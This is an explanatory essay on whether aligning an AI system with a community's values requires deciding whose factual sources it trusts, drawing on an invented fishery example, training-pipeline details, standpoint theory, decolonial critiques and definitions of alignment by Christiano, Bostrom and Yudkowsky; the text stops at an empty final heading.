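# Can an AI system be aligned with a community's values without deciding whose knowledge it trusts?

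## What the question asks and the terms it uses

AI alignment means making an AI system behave in line with the intentions or values of a person or group. The group may be a community, meaning loosely any set of people the system should serve who share some values or institutions. They need not agree about everything, and Tzeng and Dignum (2025) point out in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* that even a single community may fail to reach consensus. Two people can also appeal to the same value and reach opposite conclusions. For the good of the community, one may defend a polluting factory because it brings jobs to the region, while the other opposes it because of the pollution.

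People also ask such a system factual questions, such as whether a medicine works or how many fish are left in a bay. The sources a community could turn to disagree on many of these questions. Some writers hold that nobody can align a system with a community's values without deciding whose account of the world it should treat as authoritative, and that this decision is political. Others reply that whether a system does what people want is a separate question from which contested political aims its makers should pursue.

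The dispute depends on a distinction between values and factual beliefs. Values are what people want or think is right, as in "We owe our grandchildren a living sea." Moral beliefs count as values here. Factual beliefs are what people think is true, rightly or wrongly, as in "The cod will be gone in ten years." They include beliefs about how likely an outcome is. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, observes that engineers can in practice align a system only with people's beliefs about what is valuable, since nobody can supply it with value itself.

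### An invented fishing community

Suppose that a fishing community has to decide whether to close its season. The case and all its numbers are invented. Closing costs the community 10 units of food for certain, and it removes any danger to the stock. Fishing on costs nothing unless the stock collapses, in which case the community loses 50 units. Everyone accepts these figures, and everyone wants to lose as little food as possible on average. If p is the chance of collapse, fishing on costs an average of 50p, so closing pays when

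50p > 10, that is, when p > 20%.

Government scientists estimate from a survey that the fish stock has a 30% chance of collapse. Local fishers put the chance at 10%, based on their catches. Continued fishing would lose 15 units on average under the scientists' estimate and 5 under the fishers'. A chatbot that advises the community should recommend closing the fishery if it uses the scientists' estimate and continuing to fish if it uses the fishers', even though the community's values are the same in both cases.

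If the fishers' figure were 25% instead, continuing to fish would lose 12.5 units by their estimate, which is still more than the 10 lost by closing. The fishers and the scientists would still disagree about the sea, but closing is the better choice on either estimate, so the chatbot doesn't need to pick between them. The disagreement matters only when the 20% threshold lies between the two estimates.

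That threshold depends on the community's values. If the community counted a collapse as a loss of 120 units instead of 50, closing would be the better choice at any chance of collapse above about 8%, so even the fishers' original estimate of 10% would justify it. If the loss were 30 units, the threshold would rise to 33%, and both groups' estimates would be low enough to justify continuing to fish. A change in the community's values can therefore change whether a factual dispute affects the decision.

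With the original figures, averaging the survey's 30% and the fishers' 10% doesn't settle the decision, because closing and continuing to fish are equally good at 20%. If the survey has weight w and the fishers have weight 1 − w, the blended estimate is 10% + 20% × w, and closing is the better choice whenever w is above one half. Anyone who blends the estimates must therefore choose a weight instead of a source.

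A source has epistemic authority if a system accepts its word when sources conflict. A source may be right or wrong whether or not it has this authority. Epistemic authority also varies by subject. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gives the example of NASA, which has more authority than most sources on the moon landing. It also cites a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, so an individual can have more authority than an institution.

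The invented community is simpler than any real one because all its members count losses the same way. Decision theorists have studied expected-loss reasoning among people who differ in their values as well as their beliefs, and the results are much less clear-cut.

### How a chatbot gets its facts and its manner of answering

Which figure a real chatbot would use depends on choices that developers make at several points, and few companies publish these choices in full. An exception is Apertus, a model that ETH Zurich, EPFL and other Swiss universities built in the open. Its technical report, *Apertus* (2025), documents nearly every step.

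Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run a very large body of text through the model and the model adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts the next word fragment well. A chatbot learns most of what it can state from memory about fish or medicine at this point, so developers choose its sources when they choose the text. The Swiss team used 15 trillion word fragments, mostly from the web. They dropped every site whose owners had opted out of AI crawlers by January 2025, which removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest. For the 20 languages with the most text, they used automatic classifiers to keep the third of documents that scored highest for quality, and only the top tenth in later stages of pretraining. For the other 1,800 or so languages, they took a random sample. They added Wikipedia in the last stage.

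Other programs often determine what counts as quality. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) describes filters that rate the "educational quality" of web pages and are increasingly trained on another language model's ratings. It also notes that these methods remain largely centred on English. Knowledge the fishers have never written down cannot enter at this step.

Values also influence pretraining. The Swiss team removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages, using classifiers that look for racial, sexual and religious bias, among other things. A judgement about what is harmful therefore determined which documents the model could learn from. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that how people write about AI in the pretraining text also affects how well aligned the finished model is.

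A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it on examples of requests paired with good replies. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, uses little data compared with pretraining. OLMo 2, another fully documented model, was trained on 22.4 terabytes of pretraining text and then 939,000 fine-tuning examples, according to *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025). Fine-tuning mostly sets the manner of answering, but its examples also draw on particular sources. Of the roughly four million examples that the Swiss team used, almost 884,000 were questions and answers based on Wikipedia, and only 226 concerned the written principles that the team wanted the model to follow. Later training may also affect how a model uses what it has already learned. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared open models before and after these stages and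 reports a change in how they use the information they represent internally.

The next stage is training on preferences. Usually, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and score any answer, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The scores reflect the raters' factual beliefs as well as their values, because they cover correctness together with helpfulness and harmlessness. A rater who thinks the stock is safe may mark down an answer that predicts its collapse, and the resulting score does not show the reason.

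The Swiss team tried to separate some factual questions from ideological ones by having a language model sort the training questions into two groups. The first, about 380,000 questions, held mainly technical, factual or mathematical questions with a single right answer regardless of ideology, and a standard reward model scored the answers. The second, about 73,000, held questions whose answers depend on ideological commitments, and a charter of Swiss principles governed those answers. "How likely is the stock to collapse?" would presumably go in the first group and "Should we close the season?" in the second. The sorting was rough. It matched human labels 73% of the time, and the human volunteers, all from the two institutes, agreed unanimously on only 52% of the items, so even colleagues can apparently disagree about which questions are factual.

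Developers now commonly write down how a system should behave, then have a model use the document to produce or grade training answers. For the Swiss charter, a language model rated each answer from 1 to 9 for how well it followed the text. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* to generate training data and rank responses for its Claude models. Anthropic wants its models to have values, knowledge and wisdom, and lists these as separate things, any of which may be missing when a model behaves badly.

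Yet documents about values also contain rules about evidence. Under Article 2 of the Swiss charter, the model should use verifiable sources, clearly separate verified facts from opinion, and change its mind when stronger evidence turns up. Under a clause in Article 7, it should defer, where necessary, to the most appropriate level of expertise or authority. Among Swiss residents who took a side in the team's survey, 99.4% supported Article 2. That article does not specify whose word counts as verification, so a supporter of the scientists and a supporter of the fishers could both have endorsed it. OpenAI's corresponding document, the Model Spec, also covers factual accuracy and objectivity alongside limits on behaviour.

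In these documents, epistemic authority is easily confused with the right to direct the system. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" that ranks the company, outside developers and users by this right, for cases in which their instructions conflict. Being able to order a chatbot to answer in Spanish does not make a developer a source on fish stocks, although the developer might also order it to rely on the ministry's figures.

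The last step happens while the chatbot is answering. In retrieval, a search program fetches documents and adds them to the model's input, so the model can draw on them as well as on memory. Whoever sets up the search chooses which collection it covers. If the documents conflict, the answer depends on how the model weighs them. Schuster and colleagues tested this with 7,440 pairs of conflicting statements about fictional people, buildings and organisations. They attached invented sources to the two sides and measured how far these labels shifted the answers of 13 open models. Overall, the models favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over private persons and social-media users; 11 of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual.

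Repetition overturned this order. When a single social-media user's claim appeared twice, against one entry from a government body, all 13 models shifted towards the user's claim, although the repeat came from the same source. An explicit instruction to judge credibility and disregard repetition helped, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking. If the pattern carries over to the fishing community, a chatbot given both documents would lean towards the survey's 30% until somebody pasted in the fishers' 10% a second time. That is a guess from a narrow test, which used English questions about facts such as birth dates and headquarters and had the models pick from fixed answers.

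### Conceptual, practical and political separation

The order of the training steps suggests that developers put the facts in first and add the values afterwards. Gabriel doubted a related idea, which he called the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve the technical problem of alignment and load whatever values they like later. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by maximising a numerical reward, fits moral theories that maximise something, such as utilitarianism, more easily than theories built on rights that nobody may override. The way engineers build a system may therefore limit which values they can give it, and technical and normative choices affect each other. He still thought openness to many values was a good aim for designers. His argument concerns methods and values, and it does not settle whether the choice of factual sources is connected to either.

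That question has a conceptual, a practical and a political form.

Conceptual separation means being able to say what alignment with a group's values is without saying whose beliefs the system uses. In the fishing case, one can write the rule "close if 50p is more than 10" and leave p blank. A defender of separation will call that a complete statement of what it means to serve the community's values. A critic will answer that a rule with a blank in it doesn't determine what to do, so no one can yet say which behaviour is aligned. Whether the system needs a value for p depends on the aim of alignment. Gabriel distinguishes several candidates, among them following a person's instructions and doing what the person would want if rational and informed. A system that follows instructions can close the season on request without estimating p, but one that serves informed wishes needs an account of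 what it means to be informed, and the scientists and the fishers would give different accounts.

Practical separation means being able to change a system's values without changing which sources it trusts, and the reverse. Developers could test for this by training a chatbot to treat a collapse as twice as bad, then checking whether its estimate of the chance of collapse also changes. They could also replace the survey with the fishers' logbooks and check whether the chatbot still judges losses to be as bad as before. Even if a formula separates values from trust in sources, the trained system may not, because a single preference score can change both at once.

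Political separation means being able to settle disputes about sources without first settling disputes about power and justice. The scientists and the fishers could compare their past forecasts with what later happened to the stock, but someone would still have to decide which forecasts count and who pays for the monitoring, and the people harmed by a closure may have had no say in the survey. Standpoint theorists, who hold that a group can reach its own understanding of society by reflecting together on its position in it, have further reasons to doubt that such a comparison is neutral. Schuster and colleagues take a middle position. They think trust in institutions is generally good, but accept that lobbies can capture institutions and that marginalised individuals are sometimes more credible than the official view.

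An author can accept one of these separations and deny another. An engineer may think that values and beliefs are different and still find that every available training method changes both. A critic may hold that "aligned" has no definite meaning until someone names the sources, yet agree that developers can quickly replace one set of documents with another. Someone who accepts both the conceptual and the practical separation can still object that the ministry, and not the fishers, chooses the documents.

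## The case that whose knowledge counts is part of alignment

Philosophers and social theorists developed most of the case against separating alignment from epistemic authority decades before today's chatbots, and AI researchers have since borrowed parts of it. They seldom set it out as a single argument. Assembled from its parts, it has five premises:

1. A system cannot serve a community's values without relying on some account of the facts.
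2. What people are in a position to know depends partly on their place in society.
3. On some subjects, people with little power know more than people with a lot of it.
4. The sources and methods that developers use tend to leave out or discount what such people know.
5. Whoever chooses a system's sources gains power over the people who rely on it.

Anyone who accepts all five claims should conclude that aligning a system with a community includes a political decision about whose knowledge counts. A shorter argument leads to the same conclusion. If a system needs facts to serve a community, and whoever selects those facts gains power over the community's members, then somebody has to make a political choice even if every group knows equally much. The claims about social position and neglected knowledge explain why developers who make that choice by habit are likely to make it badly.

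### Advice depends on facts

In the invented fishing community, the right advice depended on whose estimate the chatbot used, even though everyone had the same values. Leventov defends a far more general version of this point in a forum post, *Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile*, without appealing to power or justice.

Leventov starts from active inference, a theory in which an agent compares plans and takes the first step of the one that scores best on a quantity called free energy. Each plan is a chain of actions and predicted states of the world. What people call the agent's goal is one of those predicted states, and the agent may revise or drop it at any step. Leventov concludes that there is little point in aligning goals directly, and that people should instead try to bring into agreement the models that humans and AIs use to predict the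 world. He divides these models into three parts: methodology (epistemology, logic and ethical deliberation), science (the rules by which the world changes) and fact (the world's present state). He considers methodology the most important, because parties who share it can in principle work out a common science, and the two together help them agree on facts.

He illustrates this with an AI whose goal is to make everyone happy. It would need a theory of what happiness is, a way of telling whether people are happy, and a view on whether its plan for making them happy is ethical. He thinks the shared goal would be worth almost nothing if the AI differed from humans on these.

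A commenter on the post pointed out that two copies of an agent, sharing every belief and method, would still have to compete if they were put somewhere with enough resources for only one. Leventov accepted this counterexample, which shows that shared knowledge doesn't guarantee alignment. Alignment doesn't always require shared knowledge either, since two different estimates can support the same decision. Leventov's use of the word "futile" also depends partly on his definitions. He counts ethical deliberation as methodology, so anyone who disagrees with an AI about ethics disagrees with it about method by definition.

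A more modest claim holds despite these objections. A system that advises or plans needs some account of the facts, and it sometimes matters whose account it uses.

### Knowledge and social position

*Situated Knowledges* (Haraway, 1988) is a classic feminist statement of the idea that knowledge depends on the knower's position. Haraway attacks the "god trick", the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere, and argues that anyone who sees something sees it from somewhere and by some means. Even a space probe's pictures depend on instruments that register particular signals, which technicians then reassemble and colour. For Haraway, an objective account is one whose makers acknowledge the position they see from and can answer for what they claim to see.

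Haraway rejects relativism, the view that no account of the world is better than any other. She calls it another god trick, because a person who treats all positions as equal also claims to stand nowhere. She wanted "faithful accounts of a 'real' world", and she was uneasy with sociologists who described every scientific claim as a move in a struggle for power, since feminists who accepted that description could no longer say that their own accounts were better. If the fishers put the stock's chance of collapse at 10% and the ministry put it at 30%, her approach would have the community ask how each figure came about, for instance where the survey boats took their samples and where the fishers chose to cast their nets. Nothing in her essay would justify a chatbot in saying that each figure is true for the group that holds it.

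In its weak form, the premise is hard to deny, because people in different social positions come across different evidence. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) accept a stronger form, in which social position also affects the concepts and skills people use to weigh evidence. They add that a case for listening to a wider range of people can be made without the stronger form. Feminist empiricists attribute much of the same pattern to differences in evidence alone, and the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright argues that any empiricist should share many of standpoint theorists' commitments.

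### What people with little power may know better

Standpoint theorists argue that some groups can be better guides than others, as well as knowing different things. In *The Feminist Standpoint*, Hartsock (1983) adapted Marx's idea that people exploited by an economic system have experiences that the dominant account of that system denies. For women, she traced these experiences to the sexual division of labour, especially mothering and work that provides for subsistence. She presented them as only the beginning of a standpoint because, in her view, exploited people have to organise and act politically before they understand the system that exploits them.

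Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, connected the idea to scientific method. She argued that researchers who start their inquiries from the lives of marginalised people can reach "strong objectivity", whereas traditional science reaches only a weak kind. Members of a homogeneous research community may share assumptions that none of them notices. Defenders of strong objectivity keep the usual standards of fairness to the data and predictive power. They also deny that political motives in themselves make research unreliable, since military motives have not made weapons less effective.

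Fazelpour and Fleisher reduce the tradition to three theses:

- The situated knowledge thesis: what individuals are in a position to know depends on their history and social situation.
- The achievement thesis: a standpoint is a set of resources for knowing, such as concepts and habits of attention, which people achieve by reflecting together on oppressive structures and resisting them.
- The epistemic advantage thesis: the standpoints that marginalised groups achieve can give the people who hold them better access to knowledge.

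The last thesis covers only certain subjects, chiefly the social circumstances of the group in question. Fazelpour and Fleisher's example is a Black woman in the United States who has achieved the relevant standpoint and recognises harmful behaviour that others overlook, or sees that the apparent compliment "Strong Black Woman" can work as a stereotype. People outside the group can also achieve the standpoint if they take part in the group's inquiry and gain experience of resisting the group's oppression.

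If the invented fishers had organised against earlier closures, they might understand better than the ministry how its rules treat small boats. Standpoint theory gives no comparable reason to trust them on the number of cod. They may well know the bay better than the scientists do, but that expertise would come from working on it every day. Fazelpour and Fleisher discuss this kind of expertise separately, as one of the benefits of a diverse group, whose members bring different background knowledge and are less likely to make the same mistakes. AI developers have good reason to look for both kinds of knowledge, but only knowledge about oppression depends on the more contested parts of standpoint theory.

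Standpoint theorists also disagree about what their theory is for. *Why Standpoint Matters* reports that some treat it as a method for social research, while those who treat it as a theory of knowledge differ over whether it explains how claims arise or what justifies them. If a standpoint shows people where to look, the chatbot's developer should add the fishers' logbooks to its collection. If it helps justify what they find, the chatbot should sometimes give the logbooks more weight than the survey. Harding's advice about where to start an inquiry mainly supports adding the logbooks. The advantage thesis could support giving them more weight, but only on subjects where the fishers have achieved a standpoint.

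It is difficult to test in general whether marginalised groups know more about such subjects, because someone has to establish the right answers beforehand. The claim is most convincing where outsiders can later check what insiders noticed first.

### How such knowledge goes missing

When people who label training data disagree, developers usually take a majority vote or an average, which can discard what some of the labellers know. Fazelpour and Fleisher call this perspectival homogenization, which occurs when a step in building, evaluating or aligning a system removes or weakens relevant disagreement without good reason. When people label hate speech, the annotators best placed to recognise an insult may be a minority, and a majority vote then discards their judgement. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite models that wrongly marked posts in African American English as toxic, and others that failed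 to recognise homophobic posts as hate speech.

Hate speech is partly a matter of values, but the same thing can happen with facts. Fazelpour and Fleisher describe an evaluator who spots a privacy risk in a model's output because she knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with it. Her colleagues don't know of those datasets, so she looks like an outlier and they outvote her.

Many writers describe such failures using terms from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, which Khanna and Li (2025) apply to language models in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*. Testimonial injustice occurs when a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about the speaker's identity. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people struggle to understand some kind of social experience because they lack shared concepts for it. Khanna and Li see testimonial injustice when a model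 processes a request less well in Swahili than in English. Their example of hermeneutical injustice is a body of isiZulu text without words for dinosaurs or evolution, which limits how far a model trained on it can support scientific discussion in isiZulu.

Neither example fits Fricker's definitions neatly. A model may do badly in Swahili because its developers gave it little Swahili text, even if nobody involved was prejudiced against the speakers. The missing isiZulu words are terms from mainstream science, whereas Fricker is concerned with people who cannot make sense of their own experience. Khanna and Li would answer that text is scarce because Western institutions failed to invest in digital infrastructure for the languages of formerly colonised regions.

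Khanna and Li's survey of 7,613 living languages shows a large imbalance. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but hardly appears on the platforms that matter most for training, while Icelandic, with about 320,000, is overrepresented there. Khanna and Li scored each language on its online presence and on its offline strength, which they based on speaker numbers and how far families and institutions keep the language in use. About 27% of languages scored above the median offline and below it online. These are concentrated in Africa, South and Southeast Asia and the Indigenous regions of the Americas. Khanna and Li call them "Invisible Giants" and say they have millions of speakers, although a language can score above the median with far fewer. The survey is good evidence that a great deal of knowledge never reaches the models, but weaker evidence about who wronged whom.

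Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) extended Fricker's ideas to harms beyond neglect. For example, a generative system can amplify false claims about a group or help someone fabricate them.

Postcolonial theorists attribute the imbalance to coloniality, a term from the sociologist Aníbal Quijano. He argued, as *Beyond Preference Aggregation* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) summarises, that colonial hierarchies outlasted colonial rule in the ranking of people by race, the global division of labour and the standing of different kinds of knowledge. People came to treat European knowledge as universal and other knowledge as local or unscientific. Mohamed, Png and Isaac applied this thinking to AI in an influential 2020 paper, and the literature that followed concentrated on issues such as surveillance, biased automation and the extraction of data and labour.

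Varshney (2024), in *Decolonial AI Alignment*, adds a mechanism specific to alignment, which he calls moral absolutism. Colonial rulers altered the morals of the people they governed. In South Asia, according to one history he cites, they presented their own moral philosophy as rational and secular and recast the local tradition as unreasoned religion. Varshney argues that a powerful company repeats this pattern if it treats Western ethics as universally correct and marginalizes other moral philosophies. Communities that use a closed model then have to accept whatever values the company trained into it. His remedy is to open models up to modification, to society and to the knowledge that colonialism excluded, and he proposes a technical architecture for doing so.

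The argument is conditional, and it bears more directly on values than on facts. Varshney links the two by treating a people's moral thought as part of its system of knowledge, so that suppressing how people know things also suppresses what they hold to be right. The excluded knowledge may be spiritual or tied to the land, and people may keep it in music, drama or ceremony, where no collection of text will capture it, which is a serious practical obstacle to including it. But variety in morals doesn't entail variety in facts. A fishing community could reject everything a company believes about ethics and still want the same tide tables as everyone else. The Vedic verse that Varshney quotes in favour of openness itself describes, in his rendering, many wise ways to reach one truth.

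### Choosing sources as a form of power

Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, argue that control over a chatbot's alignment is control over knowledge. They draw on Michel Foucault, who held that power and knowledge sustain each other. Powerful institutions make certain kinds of knowledge possible, and that knowledge helps them keep their position by making it seem normal.

Peter and Devlin find the same circle in how companies build chatbots. Usually only wealthy, influential organisations can train powerful models. Their online training text contains many perspectives, though by no means all. Alignment lets the company decide which perspectives the model reproduces and which it suppresses, and the company also decides what counts as harmful or helpful. Other firms then build the model into their own products, so the company's preferred views spread quickly and come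 to look ordinary.

Training on preferences tightens this control because it reduces the variety of a model's answers. Peter and Devlin point out that OpenAI's researchers, when they described the method, conceded that nobody could align one system with everyone's preferences at once, and that their own model reflected their preferences and those of their labellers. Peter and Devlin therefore think it misleading to call a chatbot misaligned when it demeans some group or leaves it out, because they see the chatbot as aligned with other people.

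The point about control holds whether or not the company's facts are right, so it is not evidence that they are wrong. The survey's 30% may be the better estimate even if it suits the ministry, and weaker groups have often used established science against the people who ruled them. Haraway's worry also applies here, since someone who treats knowledge purely as an effect of power has no grounds for preferring the fishers' logbooks. Choosing a source can thus be political, in that it gives somebody power, even when the evidence favours one source.

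Peter and Devlin want to spread this power out. They ask developers to specify which users and which purpose a model is for, to allow conflicting values to coexist, and to give the people affected real influence over training and evaluation. They consider consultation alone insufficient because the people a company consults may have no say in the final model. Whoever organises the participation would gain some of the same power, though the community could perhaps contest it more easily.

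### What developers could do differently

Fazelpour and Fleisher argue for including more people almost entirely on grounds of accuracy, though they don't dispute the political reasons. They criticise a common assumption among AI researchers that disagreement matters only in subjective tasks, where no right answer exists, and is just error in other tasks. Medical experts, for example, often disagree for good reasons about how to label clinical data. Testing a model for biological risks takes both technical knowledge and knowledge of how attackers behave, and few people have both. The more complex and uncertain a factual task is, the more developers stand to gain from people who see it differently.

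Fazelpour and Fleisher also object to having annotators work alone. Someone who must defend a judgement to a colleague has a reason to look for evidence, and the colleague has a reason to look for flaws in it. They recommend that developers collect the reasons behind each label along with the label. An answer deserves more trust if two annotators reach it by independent and reliable routes, and a judgement deserves less if the annotator can give no evidence for it. Developers should also report how much the annotators disagreed, so that later users know how confident to be.

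Fazelpour and Fleisher propose that the way a chatbot presents conflicting views should depend on the evidence. A balanced presentation is appropriate when the views are equally justified, but when a justified consensus exists, the chatbot should show views in proportion to their support, because balance would exaggerate the outliers. The fishing community's chatbot would give the two estimates equal prominence in the first case and might mention the less supported one only briefly in the second. But the scientists and the fishers would also disagree about which case applies, so even developers who care only about accuracy would have to decide whose judgment of the evidence to trust.

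### Objections from within

Several of the most damaging objections come from people who accept much of this argument. According to the achievement thesis, nobody has a standpoint simply by belonging to a group. Yet developers who want to include marginalised perspectives often recruit people by demographic category. Fazelpour and Fleisher warn that adding annotators from a marginalised group will not help unless they have had the chance to develop the relevant expertise. The developers may miss the insight they wanted and be falsely confident that they have included it.

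Haraway warned in 1988 against romanticising the views of the less powerful or claiming to see from their position. She thought their standpoints were likely to be better, because less powerful people have the most reason to notice the god trick, but she did not think those standpoints were "innocent" or exempt from criticism. She also did not think there was a single feminist standpoint to adopt.

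In a 2020 essay, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò criticised deferring to whichever member of a marginalised group happens to be present in a discussion. He argued that influential discussions are hard to get into, and that those who do get in have often had advantages that most of their group lack. Deferring to them can leave the rest of the group no better off. His objection also applies to Fazelpour and Fleisher's proposal to work with community leaders, experts and advocacy organisations. These people are more likely to have developed a standpoint, but they are also the most likely to be included already. In the fishing community, the ministry would probably hear from a boat owner who sits on its advisory committee before it heard from a deckhand.

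The deckhand and the boat owner may disagree, which makes it difficult to align a system with "the community's" knowledge. Peter and Devlin treat cultures as the changing outcome of debates among their members, and criticise projects that merge the answers into one set of general principles. Zhang and Lu more sharply criticise writers who share their decolonial outlook for reinforcing the boundaries they mean to challenge when they speak of "Global South users", "Indigenous communities" or "Western societies" as though each had one set of preferences. A well-paid software engineer in a large city and an insecurely employed content moderator may live in the same country and have very different experiences of AI. Efforts at inclusion can then turn people into data for others to represent, when the aim was to let them speak from their own knowledge.

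Zhang and Lu propose that epistemic authority should depend more on exposure to harm from AI systems than on identity. Content moderators, speakers of marginalised languages and people whom automated systems misclassify would then have more say in how developers build the systems and more opportunity to contest the results. The proposal deals well with the problem of fixed categories, but it conflates a person's claim to take part in a decision with their claim to know the relevant facts. Being at risk of harm gives someone a strong claim to take part, but doesn't necessarily make them better informed. The fishers would suffer most from an unnecessary closure, which entitles them to a hearing but also gives them a motive to believe the lower estimate.

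### The claim that alignment requires a political programme

The strongest form of this position is that no AI system can be aligned unless its makers adopt a particular political programme. A post submitted to the forum LessWrong in 2025 made this claim about anti-racism. The site rejected the post under its policy on machine-written text, and the author mostly repeats the claim rather than arguing for it.

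The researchers discussed above do not go this far. Peter and Devlin consider alignment one of several places to resist concentrated power, and say it cannot replace wider social change. Zhang and Lu describe their framework as a critical lens more than a design. Their premises also don't support the stronger conclusion. Somebody may have to make a political choice about sources, but it doesn't follow that one political programme makes that choice correctly for every community. If alignment means behaving in line with a group's values, a system could also be aligned with a group that rejects such a programme, however objectionable the result. Critics of the stronger position reply that it confuses alignment with its proponents' political aims.

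A better argument for a political condition would start from the community's own interest in the truth. Suppose the ministry had ignored the logbooks of fishers from a despised minority who worked the part of the bay where the cod were disappearing. The estimate of the risk would then be too low, and the majority would lose food along with everyone else. Even people who didn't care about justice would have a reason to correct the prejudice. But that reason applies only to prejudices that distort facts the community needs, and someone would have to show in each case that the prejudice does this.

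## The case that this confuses alignment with political aims

Opponents of this position can accept that a system needs facts and that companies have a great deal of power over its sources, but they deny that this makes the choice of sources part of alignment. Four arguments for their view concern what an AI is trying to do, how goals relate to intelligence, what people would want if they knew more, and whether truth depends on who is speaking. These arguments separate alignment from the choice of sources in different ways, and two of them are hard to combine.

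### Trying to do what someone wants

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano deliberately defines alignment narrowly: an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He compares such an AI to a human assistant doing their best for an employer. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, or miss a side effect because they don't know enough about the world. Learning more would make them a better assistant but not a more aligned one, because Christiano's definition covers motives, not knowledge or ability. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called this property intent alignment.

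Suppose an AI buys apples for its operator because it thinks the operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts this AI as aligned, because it is trying to do what the operator wants and is only mistaken about what that is. By the same reasoning, one chatbot could tell the invented fishing community to close its season because of the survey's estimate of 30%, another could tell it to keep fishing because of the fishers' estimate of 10%, and both could be aligned. If one of the estimates is poor, the chatbot that relied on it has a fault in its knowledge.

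This definition is enough to separate the two questions conceptually, since it says what alignment with the community is without saying whose estimate the system uses. Leventov thinks shared goals are worth almost nothing without shared methods and science, but under this definition part of that disagreement looks like one about the word "alignment". Christiano and Leventov can both agree that an assistant with a false picture of the world may do great damage. Christiano accepts that a broader definition would also be defensible, but he prefers the narrow one because he thinks the additional problems are much less urgent and probably need very different techniques.

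The definition doesn't specify the principal, the person or group whose wishes count. Christiano refers to the operator in 2018, to "you" in the interview, and to the designer in *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (2022). The definition works for any of them, but the company that designs a chatbot and the fishers who consult it may want different things. Christiano concedes that "what H wants", where H is the operator, is even more problematic than "trying", and he treats clarifying it as part of the alignment problem.

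People can also want an AI to rely on particular sources. If the fishers ask the chatbot to use their logbooks and it uses the survey without telling them, it is ignoring something its principal wants. Christiano's definition accommodates this without a general theory of whose knowledge counts, since the reason to use the logbooks is that the principal asked for them. But if half the community wants the logbooks and half wants the survey, someone has to decide who speaks for the community before the definition can be applied.

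### Goals and intelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis because he pictures intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. A machine could be extremely intelligent in this sense and have only one final goal, to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

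Bostrom compares the thesis to David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate action, which also requires a desire. If Hume was right, an AI could learn everything about cod without coming to care whether the fishers eat. But Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire could override them, or a very intelligent agent might never acquire them.

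The thesis supports the view that one picture of the world can serve many goals. A company that wants to sell as much fish as possible this year and a community that wants cod to remain for its grandchildren could use the same survey. The fishers and the scientists are the reverse case, since they share a goal but disagree about the sea.

Bostrom claims only that such combinations are logically possible. He adds in a note that even people who know how to build a superintelligent system may not find it easy in practice to give it an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans. His thesis therefore supports a conceptual separation but leaves open whether it can be achieved in practice.

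Some goals also depend on particular beliefs about the world. If a community wanted a chatbot to help it keep peace with the spirits of the bay, a system whose sources treat the spirits as folklore could explain the ceremonies, but it could hardly pursue the goal as the members understand it. *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) examines other possible weaknesses, including the messiness of human motivation and the possibility that moral realism is true, meaning that there are objective moral facts. If understanding such facts were enough to motivate anyone, a sufficiently intelligent system might be unable to keep certain goals. Bostrom answers that a system could be excellent at working out means to ends and still lack whatever faculty is needed to understand moral facts fully.

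### What people would want if they knew more

In 1986, the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want for them in their actual situation. His example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk is hard to digest in his condition. If he knew, he would want clear fluids, so a helper who brings him water serves him better than one who brings the milk he asked for.

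Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to AI in 2004 and called it coherent extrapolated volition. He suggested that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, to the extent that their wishes would then agree.

On this approach, the fishing community's chatbot should use the best available evidence, whoever it comes from, because the fishers want the stock to last and so would want a good estimate of the danger. If the logbooks have predicted past collapses better than the survey, the chatbot should use the logbooks. Nobody has to decide whether fishers in general deserve more trust than scientists.

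This approach gives up conceptual separation, because what people would want if they were informed depends on what they are told. It is therefore hard to combine with Christiano's definition, which doesn't require the AI to have its facts right. An assistant that mistakenly buys apples for someone who prefers oranges has intent alignment but doesn't do what an informed operator would want.

The approach does separate alignment from politics in one sense, because what the chatbot should do depends on the truth about the cod, which doesn't depend on who has power. But no developer can consult a fully informed fisher. The developer has to rely on someone's best estimate instead, and whoever supplies it gains the kind of power that Peter and Devlin describe. A confident developer could even overrule the fishers on the grounds that they would agree if they understood more.

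The approach may also fit humanity better than a single community. A commenter on Christiano's 2022 post suggested that the values of many smaller groups may not be well defined. Moral progress might require a large, diverse population whose members have roughly equal power, and a small group reflecting alone might get stuck or go insane. If so, Yudkowsky's procedure might give no answer for the fishing community.

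### Truth and who asserts it

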